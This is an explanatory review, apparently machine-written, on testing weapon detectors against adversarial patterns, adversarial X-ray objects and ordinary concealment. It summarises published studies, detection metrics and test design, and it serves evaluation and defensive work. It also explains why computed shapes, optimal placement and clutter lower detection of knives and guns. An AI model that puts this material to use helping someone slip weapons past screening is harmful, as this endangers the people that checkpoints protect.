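# Adversarial camouflage and concealment against weapon detectors: what tests have found and how to design them

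## How weapon detectors work and how their errors are measured

Weapon detectors automatically flag guns, knives or other prohibited items in camera video, X-ray images of bags, or the signals of walk-through scanners. Airports have X-rayed bags for decades, and since the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a growing number of American school districts have bought camera software and scanners. All of these systems miss some weapons and flag some harmless objects. A detector may miss a weapon because somebody hid it in an ordinary way, because somebody computed a pattern or shape that makes the software err, or without anyone having tried to fool it. Tests measure these failures in very different ways, and some of the most quoted numbers are not miss rates.

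### What each family can sense

Camera software analyses video from the security cameras that a building usually already has. It labels each object in a frame, for example as a dog, a person or a possible gun, and sends frames that seem to show a gun to staff at a remote centre. If they confirm the gun, the police get an alert. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports a claimed time of under five seconds for the whole process. Because a camera records light from surfaces, the software can only find a weapon that is in view of a camera with detection switched on. At Antioch High School in Nashville, in January 2025, the gun was never in view of such a camera. The software may also miss a visible weapon, as *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) warns that common detection methods may not perform robustly in harder real-world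 scenes.

An X-ray scanner records how much of a beam passes through a bag, which depends on the density and type of the material in the way. Most security scanners use more than one beam energy and add artificial colours that represent types of material. An object's surface colour barely affects the image, while its shape and its overlap with other things matter a great deal. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vast majority of scanners in service take a single view, so everything along the beam's path appears in one flat image. Computed tomography (CT) builds a three-dimensional volume from many slices and carries more information, but it is slower and the equipment costs much more. The review also says that people still do most of the inspecting. An automatic detector at a checkpoint therefore usually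 works beside a human screener, and a test report has to specify which of them was measured.

Walk-through scanners produce no picture. They use an alternating magnetic field, which induces an opposing field in any conductor that passes through it, as NIJ SSBT CoE's *Body Screening Market Survey* (2014), a report to the US Justice Department, illustrates for metal detectors. Newer products add a classifier. The best known is Express, from the Massachusetts company Evolv. According to an Evolv sales document, low-frequency radio waves magnetise metal objects or drive currents in them, and the system describes each response by a "magnetic polarizability tensor", a set of numbers for how strongly an object responds to a field from each direction. Evolv (2024), announcing a patent, says the system then classifies objects as threats or non-threats.

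How much this distinguishes Express from a metal detector is disputed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint over Evolv's advertising in November 2024, and Evolv settled. The digital-rights group EFF quotes the complaint as alleging that "the only things that Express scanners detect are metallic" and that harmless metal can set off the alarm. If so, the classifier may sort metal objects well or badly, but it receives no signal from anything else.

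### From an image to an alarm

The software behind camera and X-ray systems is an object detector, a neural network trained on images in which people have drawn a box around each weapon and labeled it. Given a new image, it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks detections from more to less certain, but it need not be a true probability. Among detections labeled "gun" with a score of 0.8, more or fewer than 80% may be correct.

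Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, give a typical recent example. They trained a camera detector on 14,336 images with a single label, "weapon", for firearms, blades and blunt objects, reasoning that an alarm depends on whether a weapon is present, not on its type. They kept images of phones, wallets, cards and banknotes as non-weapon examples, so that training penalised the network for flagging them.

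Someone then has to set the operating threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. This table shows the effect of changing only the threshold in an invented test with 1,000 bags, of which 50 hold one weapon each and 950 are harmless. The detector's scores are the same in every row.

| Operating threshold | Weapons that raise an alarm (of 50) | Miss rate | Harmless bags that raise an alarm (of 950) | False-alarm rate |
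|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48 | 4% | 190 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 10% | 57 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 35 | 30% | 19 | 2% |

All three rows describe the same detector. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 4% miss rate and the 2% false-alarm rate, even though no customer would get both at once. So a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and tests should use the threshold that the site uses.

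Real systems show the same trade-off between detection and false alarms. After a student brought a knife through an Express scanner in October 2022 and stabbed a schoolmate, school officials raised the sensitivity, and the FTC says the false-alarm rate was then 50%. Dumitru and Spînu measured the trade-off in their system's fire and smoke detector. A set of filters cut its false-alarm rate on still images from 19.4% to 8.9%, but also cut the share of fires and smoke it detected from 89.7% to 53.6%.

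Researchers also use two other measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real weapons that the detector finds, so on a given set of images it is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and it depends heavily on how common weapons are in the test. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented test yields 45 correct alarms out of 102, a precision of 44%. At a checkpoint where one bag in 10,000 holds a weapon, the same detector with the same error rates would raise about 600 false alarms for every bag that holds one, and its precision would drop below 0.2%. Dumitru and Spînu's camera detector reached a precision of 94.3% on 2,191 test images, but about four in five of those images contained a weapon. In SIXray, a public collection of more than a million X-ray scans from subway stations, fewer than one scan in a hundred contains a prohibited item.

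Error rates also depend on whether a test counts images or armed people. The same camera detector had a recall of 90.2% on single images. In service, a weapon may appear in hundreds of frames, which gives the software many chances to find it. But the running system discards detections that score below 0.7 and raises an alarm only after detecting a weapon in several frames. Recall per image therefore isn't enough to calculate the miss rate per armed person, which requires a test that counts armed people.

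### What mAP measures

Research papers mostly report mean average precision, or mAP. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for sorting detection errors, set out how evaluators compute it. They match each real object to at most one detected box, which must carry the right label and overlap the real object's box by enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU): the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. The usual minimum is 0.5. Any box left without a match counts as a false positive. The evaluators then sort all detections of one class by score and go down the list, computing precision and recall at each step. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve of precision *p* against recall *r*, and mAP is the mean over all *N* classes:

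$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr, \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} AP_n$$

A wrong label lowers the mAP, but it doesn't raise the miss rate if the detector still sounds an alarm. Suppose a test set holds ten guns, ten folding knives and ten straight knives, one to a bag. A detector boxes all thirty with scores above the threshold, so every bag sets off an alarm and the miss rate is zero. But it labels five of the straight knives as folding knives. The AP for straight knives falls to 0.5, because the detector has correctly labelled only five of the ten. The AP for folding knives also falls, because the five mislabelled knives count there as false positives. If those five score higher than all the real folding knives, that AP falls to 0.67. The AP for guns stays at 1, so the mAP is 0.72.

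Cani and colleagues compared ten detectors on six X-ray datasets. One of these, OPIXray, has five classes, four of which are kinds of knife.

A loosely drawn box has a similar effect. A stricter version of the measure averages scores over minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. On OPIXray, a widely used detector called YOLOv8 scored 0.868 with the usual minimum and 0.413 on the stricter version. Both scores came from the same images and detections, and the difference would not matter to a guard who opened the bag.

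Bolya and colleagues sort detection errors into six types: wrong label, poor location, both at once, duplicate boxes, boxes on background, and missed objects. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) still uses this scheme, because the usual mAP computation needs confidence scores and the models it tests don't give them. Most of these distinctions don't matter for a weapon alarm, which is judged by whether it goes off when a weapon is present and stays silent when the scene is harmless. A wrong label is dangerous only if the detector also has labels for harmless objects. For example, a knife labelled "umbrella" would be missed, but one labelled "scissors" would still raise the alarm if scissors are on the prohibited list.

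A detector with a respectable mAP can also have a poor miss rate, because mAP averages over every possible threshold, while a site runs at one. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that AP gives no guidance on where to set the threshold, and *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) shows three sets of detections with the same AP but very different precision-recall curves. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats mAP as a way to compare algorithms that shows relatively little about how one configuration performs in absolute terms. Comparing algorithms seems the right use for it. If a paper reports that an attack halved a detector's mAP, the attack had some effect, but a buyer cannot tell from that figure alone how many weapons would have raised no alarm.

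### How much a small test can tell

Many tests in this field present a few dozen weapons or fewer. If 5 of 50 raise no alarm, the measured miss rate is 10%, but that count depends partly on chance, and a repeat of the test could easily give 3 or 8. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range computed from the counts. If the test were repeated many times, ranges computed this way would contain the true miss rate at least 95% of the time.

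The standard exact method, Clopper-Pearson, calculates an interval for the miss rate from *k* misses in *n* presentations. The upper end is the miss rate at which *k* or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would occur that rarely. For 5 misses in 50, the interval is 3% to 22%. For 50 misses in 500, also 10%, it is 7.5% to 13%.

A test with no misses also needs a confidence interval. If a detector misses none of 20 weapons, the interval for its miss rate still extends up to 17%. Bringing the upper end down to 5% or lower requires 72 presentations without a miss.

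Dumitru and Spînu also tested the fire detector on video, with and without a step that requires it to confirm a fire over several frames. Without the step, it caught all 24 clips with fire or smoke and gave a false alarm on 13 of 25 harmless ones. With the step, it caught 23 of 24 and gave a false alarm on 1 of 25. They conclude that the step sharply reduced false alarms with a negligible loss of sensitivity. The counts support the claim about false alarms, because the intervals for the false-alarm rate, 31% to 72% without the step and 0.1% to 20% with it, do not overlap. There are too few clips to confirm that the loss of sensitivity is negligible, since one miss in 24 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.1% to 21%.

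An interval also accounts only for chance. It assumes that the presentations are independent, but fifty frames of one person holding one gun are much closer to one presentation than to fifty. It does not correct for a test that used easier weapons, better light or emptier bags than the site has.

### Three causes of a miss

Tracing how far the weapon's signal got helps identify the remedy for each miss. Sometimes the sensor never recorded the signal, as at Antioch. Better software would not have prevented that miss, and the remedy is more coverage or a different kind of sensor.

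In other cases the sensor recorded the weapon, but it was partly covered or its signal was mixed with those of other objects. X-ray images are prone to this because objects overlap in them. PIDray, a dataset of scans from airport, subway and railway checkpoints, has a separate test set of deliberately hidden items. All ten detectors that Cani and colleagues tried did worse on it than on the easy set. YOLOv8's mean average precision (mAP), for example, fell from 0.911 to 0.797, though mAP does not measure how many more items would have passed without an alarm. Scanning the bag from more angles can help, as can having a screener open it.

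Sometimes the weapon is clearly visible in the recording, but the detector still misses it. It may draw no box at all, or draw one with a score of 0.45 when the threshold is 0.5. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) argues that the usual measures describe such failures only coarsely, and looks for the stage inside the detector where the object was lost. Retraining the detector or lowering the threshold may fix these misses.

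A tester can often tell these cases apart by looking at the stored image and the scores below the threshold, if the vendor makes both available. A separate failure occurs when the alarm sounds and a person dismisses it. This counts as a failure of the whole operation but is not included in the detector's miss rate.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Improvised concealment is hiding an item with ordinary things, such as clutter or a covering, without using computation to defeat the detector. It mostly works by blocking or obscuring the weapon's signal.

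An adversarial pattern is one computed to make a detector err. It is called a patch if it covers a small area and camouflage if it covers most of a surface. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, trace the idea to the discovery in 2014 that changes to an image too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network give a wrong answer. If a network *h* turns an image *x* into the correct answer *y*, the attacker looks for a change *σ*, smaller than some fixed limit, such that *h*(*x* + *σ*) ≠ *y*. Changes that faint rarely survive printing, shifting light and movement in front of a real camera, so physical attacks use visible patterns. It therefore matters whether researchers ran a digital test, on altered image files, or a physical test, in which real objects pass a real camera or scanner. The survey covers attacks on software that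 finds, identifies or follows people. These make attacks on weapon detectors plausible, but the survey reports no measurements of any.

An adversarial object is a physical object whose computed shape, rather than its colouring, makes a detector err. X-ray scanners are the natural target for such attacks, and Cani and colleagues list a dataset, X-Adv, that has test images made with such objects.

Computed attacks are designed to make a detector misread an image, but some of their effect may come from plain obstruction. A patch on a gun covers part of the gun, and an extra object in a bag may overlap the weapon. A good experiment therefore includes a control, either a blank patch of the same size or an ordinary object in the same position, to show how much the computation added.

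In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can use them to compute the attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the internals, as is usual with a commercial product. They can still compute an attack on a model they have and hope it works on the target, which researchers call transfer. Nguyen and colleagues regard transfer as what makes black-box attacks a real threat. How often attacks transfer has to be measured on each detector, because a high success rate in a white-box test doesn't show it.

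An evaluation has to state its assumptions about the attacker in a threat model: what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can try repeatedly. For example, a student might carry a knife into school once, knowing only that there is a scanner at the door, while a group might own the same scanner and rehearse against it for months. The group can also mount an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. A miss rate measured against the student's single attempt does not estimate the miss rate against the group.

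## Experiments with adversarial patterns against camera detectors

Almost all published experiments with adversarial patterns and cameras have been attempts to hide people or vehicles. In white-box digital tests, the best recent patterns hide a person in more than nine images out of ten. The effect is often smaller in front of a real camera, sometimes only a few percentage points. Nobody appears to have published a test of these patterns against a camera gun detector, so any claim about guns is an inference from results on people and cars.

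### Why a computed pattern can suppress a detection

A detector computes scores from pixel values using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the detector's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. The same calculation can show how a small change to each pixel would alter a score. An attacker who has the model keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels until the score for "person" drops.

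Shifting each pixel in the direction that lowers the detector's score works far better than adding random noise, because the small changes add up. A toy detector might compute its score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with each weight equal to plus or minus 0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundred times less. Real detectors are not weighted sums, but over small changes they behave enough like them for the comparison to be useful.

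Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem because, as Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) point out in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, a typical test set contains no images designed to mislead the model.

A pattern on a real object has to work from many positions, so the attacker computes it over many simulated views at once. In general form:

$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\, s\big(t(x, p)\big) \Big]$$

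Here *p* is the pattern and *x* is a picture of a scene with the person or object in it. The term *t* is a random draw of viewing conditions, such as angle, distance and light, which the computer applies to the scene with the pattern in place. The detector's confidence score for the object in the resulting image is *s*. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all these draws, and "arg min" means the pattern for which that average is lowest. Researchers usually add a term that keeps the pattern printable.

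The average covers only the conditions that the attacker thought to simulate, and the pattern may fail outside them. It is also an average of scores, whereas an alarm depends on whether the score crosses a threshold. A pattern can lower the average a good deal without causing a single miss.

### The 2019 demonstration

Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, then a popular detector, in a white-box test. They pasted a computed patch onto people in a public set of pedestrian photographs, varied its size, rotation and brightness at random, and measured how many people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4. They repeated the test with a patch of random noise as a control.

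Recall was 100% with no patch, 87.14% with the noise patch and 26.46% with the best computed patch. Covering part of the person with noise therefore caused about 13% of people to be missed, and computing the pattern added about 61 percentage points. Two other patches, computed to lower differently defined scores, left recall at 39.31% and 77.58%. The weaker one lowered recall only about ten points more than noise did. One patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" label seemed to override the "person" label.

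The 100% covers only the people YOLOv2 detected in the clean photographs, because the researchers used those detections as the answer key. The figures therefore measure how many of those detections the patch removed. The researchers also varied the patch during testing in the same way as when they computed it, which favours the attack.

The researchers then printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but they gave no counts. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

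*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2019 patch as a baseline against the newer YOLOv5. The patch hid a simulated person in 12.6% of images, about the same as a randomly generated camouflage that was not optimized against any detector (12.8%). A security manager who tested a current system with the best-known patch from the literature could easily mistake the failure of that one patch for a failure of adversarial patterns in general.

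### Whole outfits, angles and distance

Most recent work covers all of a person's clothing instead of having them hold up one patch. Wang and colleagues build a camouflage texture from small tiles and compute both the tiles and their arrangement. For their digital test, they dressed a 3D human figure in the texture and placed it in street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and night, producing 1,216 test images. YOLOv5 missed the figure in 97.5% of them.

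Some of that gain comes from area alone. When the researchers repeated the 2019 patch across the whole outfit, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 62.1%. That matters for weapons, which offer much less surface than a suit of clothes.

Their comparison by viewing angle shows why a single success rate can mislead. Their own camouflage hid the figure in more than 95% of images from every horizontal angle, while AdvCaT, a clothing camouflage from 2023, ranged from 19.6% to 77.0% depending on the angle. AdvReal, a newer patch, hid the figure in 46.6% of views from one side, but random camouflage hid it in 49.3% from the same side because the detector was bad at finding that figure from that angle.

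Distance has a similar effect. This table gives the share of digital test images in which the detector missed the figure.

| Distance from camera | AdvTiles camouflage | Random camouflage | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79.1 |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 24.0% | 70.4 |
| 6.0 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 62.9 |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% | 41.7 |
| 9.0 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 28.6 |

As the figure gets smaller in the frame, the detector misses it more often in random camouflage but less often in computed camouflage, so computing the pattern gives less advantage. At 9 metres, just over half of the misses would also have happened with random camouflage.

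Wang and colleagues also had the clothing made and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. They report a success rate above 90% from most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage, used as a control, had almost no effect. This is the strongest physical result among the recent studies, but the main text doesn't give the number of wearers or recordings. It also doesn't break the physical results down by distance, the factor that weakened the digital results most.

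It is hard to make a pattern work from several angles because a change that lowers the detector's score from the front may raise it from the side. In *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reweight the adjustments to reduce these conflicts and model how light falls on the surface. They report better results than earlier methods across viewpoints, distances and lighting, both in simulation and in physical tests.

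### Single frames and whole videos

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that success in single frames is a poor guide to how a surveillance system performs. A pattern that hides a person in one frame may have little practical effect if the system detects the person again a moment later. They add that results from ordinary colour cameras may be weak evidence about night-time systems that combine visible light with thermal imaging.

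Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) address the first of these problems in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. They compute patterns for a shirt, trousers and hat over entire simulated walks, with moving cloth and changing light, and report that the finished garments reliably suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings.

Zhou and colleagues' headline measure is the share of frames in each video in which the attack succeeds, averaged over the videos. A high score doesn't mean that the person goes undetected. If a person is in view for 100 frames and the pattern succeeds in 90, the score is 90%, but the detector has still found the person ten times, and a system that needs three detections would raise the alarm. A frame also counts as a success if the detector finds the person but draws the box too inaccurately. Zhou and colleagues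 also report the detector's average confidence in the frames where that confidence is highest. This is closer to what a security team needs to know, because those frames are the most likely to trigger an alarm.

### Patterns that people notice less

Early adversarial patterns were garish, and a guard might notice someone wearing one, so several groups now try to compute patterns that also look natural. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) start from a pattern that matches a vehicle's surroundings and adjust it against detectors, while a second model scores how natural the result looks. They trained this model on ratings by GPT-4o, after checking on seven kinds of camouflage that GPT-4o's average ratings tracked those of 20 volunteers.

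Making the camouflage look natural weakened the attack. In simulation, YOLOv8's average precision was 0.556 on the bare vehicle. It fell to 0.124 when the researchers dropped both naturalness constraints, and to 0.218 at the balance they chose. These scores can't be read as miss rates.

The researchers then printed the patterns, stuck them on a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. YOLOv8's detection score rose from 0.739 on the bare truck to 0.838 with their camouflage. Only one of the six patterns tested brought the score below that of the bare truck, to 0.715. The score for a second detector, GroundingDINO, fell from 0.922 to 0.802. The researchers conclude that their method is effective in real-world scenarios, but the YOLOv8 result contradicts this.

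Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, use an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they resemble either their surroundings or something common in the scene. Participants in their human study chose this method over two older ones as the best match to the reference area in 53.1% of cases when the vehicle was made to resemble its surroundings, and in 85.3% when it was made to resemble something common in the scene. The study did not test whether a passer-by would notice the vehicle.

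If a pattern suppresses a weapon detection, remote reviewers never get the image, however strange the pattern looks. Guards and bystanders at the entrance can still notice it, so an inconspicuous pattern matters mainly where people are on site.

### Transfer to models the attacker doesn't have

An attack on a commercial product usually depends on transfer, and the evidence on transfer has shifted unevenly since 2019. A camouflage that Wang and colleagues computed against YOLOv8 hid the figure from YOLOv5 in 75.8% of images, from the 2026 detector YOLO26 in 63.2%, and from FCOS, which has a different design, in 97.2%. The team chose these results as examples of good transfer, so they are not averages.

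Fang and colleagues also found strong transfer. They computed their edits against Faster R-CNN and tested them on ground-level photographs with other detectors. The average precision of YOLOv5 fell from 88.3% to 30.2%, and that of YOLOv8 from 90.7% to 39.0%. When they asked multimodal language models whether the same kind of images contained a vehicle, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 31.8%. However, their method repaints the vehicle separately for every photograph, which a physical attacker can't do, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly model three-dimensional shape or changes of viewpoint. In their only physical test, they projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models, and detection confidence dropped.

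By contrast, a university thesis, Quaranta (2025), tested existing patches from the literature on newer models and found that they had limited effect, much like the 2019 patch. An old pattern from the internet is probably a weak threat to a current detector, but a new pattern that a capable attacker computes against several modern models is a more serious one.

### A full-size car outdoors

Most physical tests of vehicle camouflage use scale models, because wrapping a real car is slow and expensive. For *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in a pattern that earlier work had computed against YOLOv3. They photographed the car with and without the wrap, facing each compass direction, from close up, from far away and from a rooftop. They ran 394 photographs through six standard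 detectors at a threshold of 0.25, and compared the results with simulation.

The table gives miss rates for the three detectors they tested in both settings.

| Detector | Simulation, bare | Simulation, camouflaged | Outdoors, bare | Outdoors, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% | 59.50% | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% | 63.20% | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% | 63.27% | 0.00% | 2.50% |

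In simulation, the camouflage raised the miss rate of RT-DETR by 50 points, more than for either of the others. Outdoors it raised it by 2.5 points, the least of the three. So the ranking of detectors in simulation did not even predict which would be most vulnerable outside. For two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, the outdoor miss rate was slightly lower with the camouflage than without it. Di and colleagues attribute this partly to the week that passed between the two sets of photographs, which suggests that differences of a few points in this study could come from the weather or the camera position.

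Results on scale models did not always fall in between. RT-DETR's miss rate rose from 32.78% to 62.78%, but YOLOv5's fell from 31.56% to 19.84%. A successful test on a model car is weak evidence about a real car.

When the attack failed outdoors, it often still lowered the detector's confidence, in one example from 0.90 to 0.74 for the car. That is well above the study's threshold of 0.25, so the car was still detected. But the camera weapon detector described earlier discards anything below 0.7 in service, and at such a threshold a drop of that size can decide whether there is an alarm. Miss rates from studies with low thresholds may therefore understate how often the same pattern would cause misses in service.

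### Why the effect shrinks

Di and colleagues name several causes for the loss between simulation and the street:

- The real car was a different model from the simulated one, so they had to stretch, crop and rejoin the pattern to fit it.
- They enlarged the pattern from the size for a 1:24 scale model, which blurred and distorted it.
- Printing, surface reflection, natural light and other noise changed how the pattern looked to the camera.
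- Windows, wheels and headlights stayed uncovered, and the car kept its outline, so the detectors still had familiar features to go on.
- The detectors had learned from a very large and varied set of photographs, which may have made them rely more on shape than on surface texture.

In the first three causes, the detector doesn't receive the pattern as computed. The attacker chose the best *p* for one set of simulated conditions *t*, but the detector received a slightly different *p* under conditions the simulation didn't include. Since the attack depends on many small effects adding up in the same direction, modest errors in colour or alignment can undo much of it. The last two causes concern how much other evidence the detector has.

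Nguyen and colleagues list further difficulties for patterns on people: clothes bend, the wearer moves, and several cameras with different lenses and positions may record the same person. In a smaller physical experiment, Saukh and co-authors found that the success of patches against a YOLO detector depended notably on size, position, rotation, brightness and hue. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) examined an attack on a vehicle detector because such attacks can be sensitive to the type of object and its orientation, position and scale.

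Low light can also weaken the camouflage. In 200 photographs that Di and colleagues took from late afternoon into twilight, YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car 7.6% of the time, against 17% in daylight. They suggest that the camera no longer captured the fine texture, so the detectors relied on the outline. They report no twilight figure for the bare car, so it is unclear how much effect the camouflage still had.

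The pattern seemed to work better from above. In 26 drone photographs, different detectors labelled the car as a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. The photographs showed mostly the roof, which the pattern covered completely. Again, there is no reported miss rate for the car without the pattern, and detectors trained mainly on ground-level photographs might struggle with a view from above anyway.

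The full-size test also lacked a control wrap. Without a second car in a bright but random pattern, nobody can say how much of the rise from 3.87% to 17.00% came from the computed design and how much from an unusual paint job. The simulated images were also harder, since YOLOv5 missed even the bare car in 28.78% of them. Part of the difference between the simulated and outdoor results may just reflect easier photographs outdoors.

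How much an attack loses between the computer and the camera depends on how carefully the attacker prepares it and how much of the object it can cover, so this study does not support a general discount such as halving the digital result. The clothing of Wang and colleagues kept most of its effect in front of a real camera. They tested their own pattern on the kind of garment they had computed it for, and it covered most of the wearer, while the car in this study carried a pattern meant for another vehicle.

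### What this says about guns

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested an adversarial pattern against a camera gun detector, academic or commercial. Vendors may have run such tests privately. The lack of published attacks therefore isn't evidence that gun detectors resist them, and the studies of person and vehicle detectors don't establish that gun detectors would fail.

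The closest published work on small objects is *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which covers patches that make the detector in a self-service shop miss a product, report one that isn't there or confuse one product with another. It concludes that patches can severely disrupt such systems. Like guns, shop goods are small and often held in the hand, so the work makes an attack on gun detectors more plausible. But products come in standard packaging with familiar colours, and a shop camera is usually close to them.

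An attacker faces more obstacles with a gun than in the person studies. A gun takes up few pixels in a typical security video, so the camera may not record any fine detail on it. Its surface is small and often partly covered by a hand, and its quick movements add blur. All the evidence above on distance and coverage suggests that a pattern on so small an object would lose much of its effect.

The same features also make guns harder to detect, which is the main reason not to be reassured. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* lists small size, poor video quality, changing light and resemblance to other objects as the main obstacles to finding guns in video, even when nobody is trying to fool the software. If a detector gives a visible gun a score of 0.72 and the threshold is 0.7, a weak pattern or a shadow might be enough to cause a miss, and the two would look the same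 in a test without controls.

How far the person studies apply also depends on the product's design. Some would bear directly on a system that first looks for people and then searches only those parts of the image for guns, but much less on one that searches the whole frame. A buyer can ask the vendor which design the product uses.

Ordinary concealment is also much simpler than any computation, and making a camera detector more resistant to adversarial patterns does nothing against it.

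## Experiments on X-ray baggage detectors: adversarial objects and ordinary concealment

Researchers have published a computed attack on X-ray baggage detectors, but not on camera gun detectors. On scans from a commercial machine, adversarial objects placed where they worked best cut a knife detector's mAP from 91 to 33 out of 100. Random placement reduced it only to 76, a drop not much larger than another detector's on items that people had hidden by ordinary means. These figures are not miss rates, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

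### Why a printed pattern disappears in an X-ray image

A layer of ink can change every pixel of an object in a photograph, but an X-ray scanner measures only how much intensity its beam loses in the bag. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference, start from the standard law for this loss:

$$I = I_0\, e^{-\mu x}$$

Here *I*₀ is the intensity of the beam before it enters an object, *I* is the intensity that comes out, and *x* is the object's thickness. The attenuation coefficient *μ* depends on the density and atomic composition of the material. If the beam crosses several objects, each removes a share of what the previous ones let through, so the exponents add up:

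$$I = I_0\, e^{-(\mu_1 x_1 + \mu_2 x_2 + \dots)}$$

This formula does not include surface colour, and ink affects the result only through its thickness, which is tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contents of a bag at one pixel give an exponent of 1, so that 36.79% of the beam gets through. If a printed pattern adds 0.0005 to the exponent, 36.77% gets through. An image with 256 brightness levels would normally show both values as the same level.

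A pattern printed in ink doesn't show up even when the scanner uses two beam energies. Absorption depends strongly on the material's atomic number at the lower energy and mostly on its density at the higher energy (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026, *CRaFT-XDet*). A layer of ink doesn't noticeably change either reading, so the artificial colour that the scanner derives from them stays the same.

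The remaining factor is shape. Where an object is thicker, *x* is larger and less of the beam gets through, so the object's shape determines both its outline and the lighter and darker areas inside it. A computed shape can therefore mislead a detector in an X-ray image, as a computed pattern does in a photograph. Shape alone can also work on cameras. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that a plain white shape with a computed outline stopped a detector from finding a person.

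Ordinary clutter also makes detection harder because the exponents add. At each pixel the sensor records one total for everything in the beam's path, and the software has to work out how much of that total comes from a knife and how much from the objects above and below it. The artificial colours mix in the same way.

### The digital test and its control

Liu and colleagues simulated X-ray images of an object in a way that let them calculate how small changes to its shape would alter the detector's scores. They used these calculations to adjust the shape step by step, much as attacks on camera-based detectors adjust pixels. They also used a computer to search for the position in the bag where the object most disrupted detection.

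For the digital test, the team added simulated objects to scans from OPIXray, a dataset of 8,885 synthetic images showing knives and scissors. They attacked four detectors in a white-box test. SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose, while DOAM and LIM have components meant for X-ray images, which in DOAM's case are meant to help with partly hidden items. As a control, the team repeated the test with objects left in the plain shape from which the optimisation starts. The table gives mAP out of 100.

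| Detector | No added objects | Unoptimised objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23 | 61.46 | 19.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92 | 53.05 | 23.33 |
| DOAM | 74.02 | 67.79 | 23.05 |
| LIM | 73.07 | 66.44 | 22.46 |

The control uses plain objects to measure the effect of putting extra things in the bag, which adds clutter and may cover part of the knife. The researchers tried to keep the objects from covering the knife, but their settings still allowed some overlap. The plain objects lowered DOAM's score by 6 points, and computing adversarial objects lowered it by another 45.

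However, the computation both changed the objects' shape and chose their position. In a separate comparison on DOAM, the team kept the computed shapes and varied only how they chose the position. The mAP was 51.64 with a fixed position, 38.11 with a random one from the permitted area, and 23.05 with the full search. The search therefore lowered mAP by at least 15 points compared with either alternative. The description of the unoptimised objects doesn't specify whether they were also placed in the best position. If they weren't, the 45 points reflect the combined effect of shape and position. Testing plain objects in the computed positions would have isolated the effect of shape.

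The plain objects lowered the scores of DOAM and LIM, which are designed for X-ray images, by 6 to 7 points, and those of the two general-purpose detectors by 11 to 12. The X-ray designs' apparent advantage with clutter disappeared under attack, when all four detectors scored between 19 and 23. It also didn't carry over to HiXray, a second collection, where the plain objects lowered the scores of DOAM and LIM more than those of the other two.

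The averages also obscure SSD's weakness on straight knives, which plain objects can hide without a computed attack. SSD's average precision for straight knives was only 37.82 to begin with, and it fell to 17.86 with plain objects and 1.46 with adversarial ones. For scissors, plain objects reduced it only from 92.49 to 90.20.

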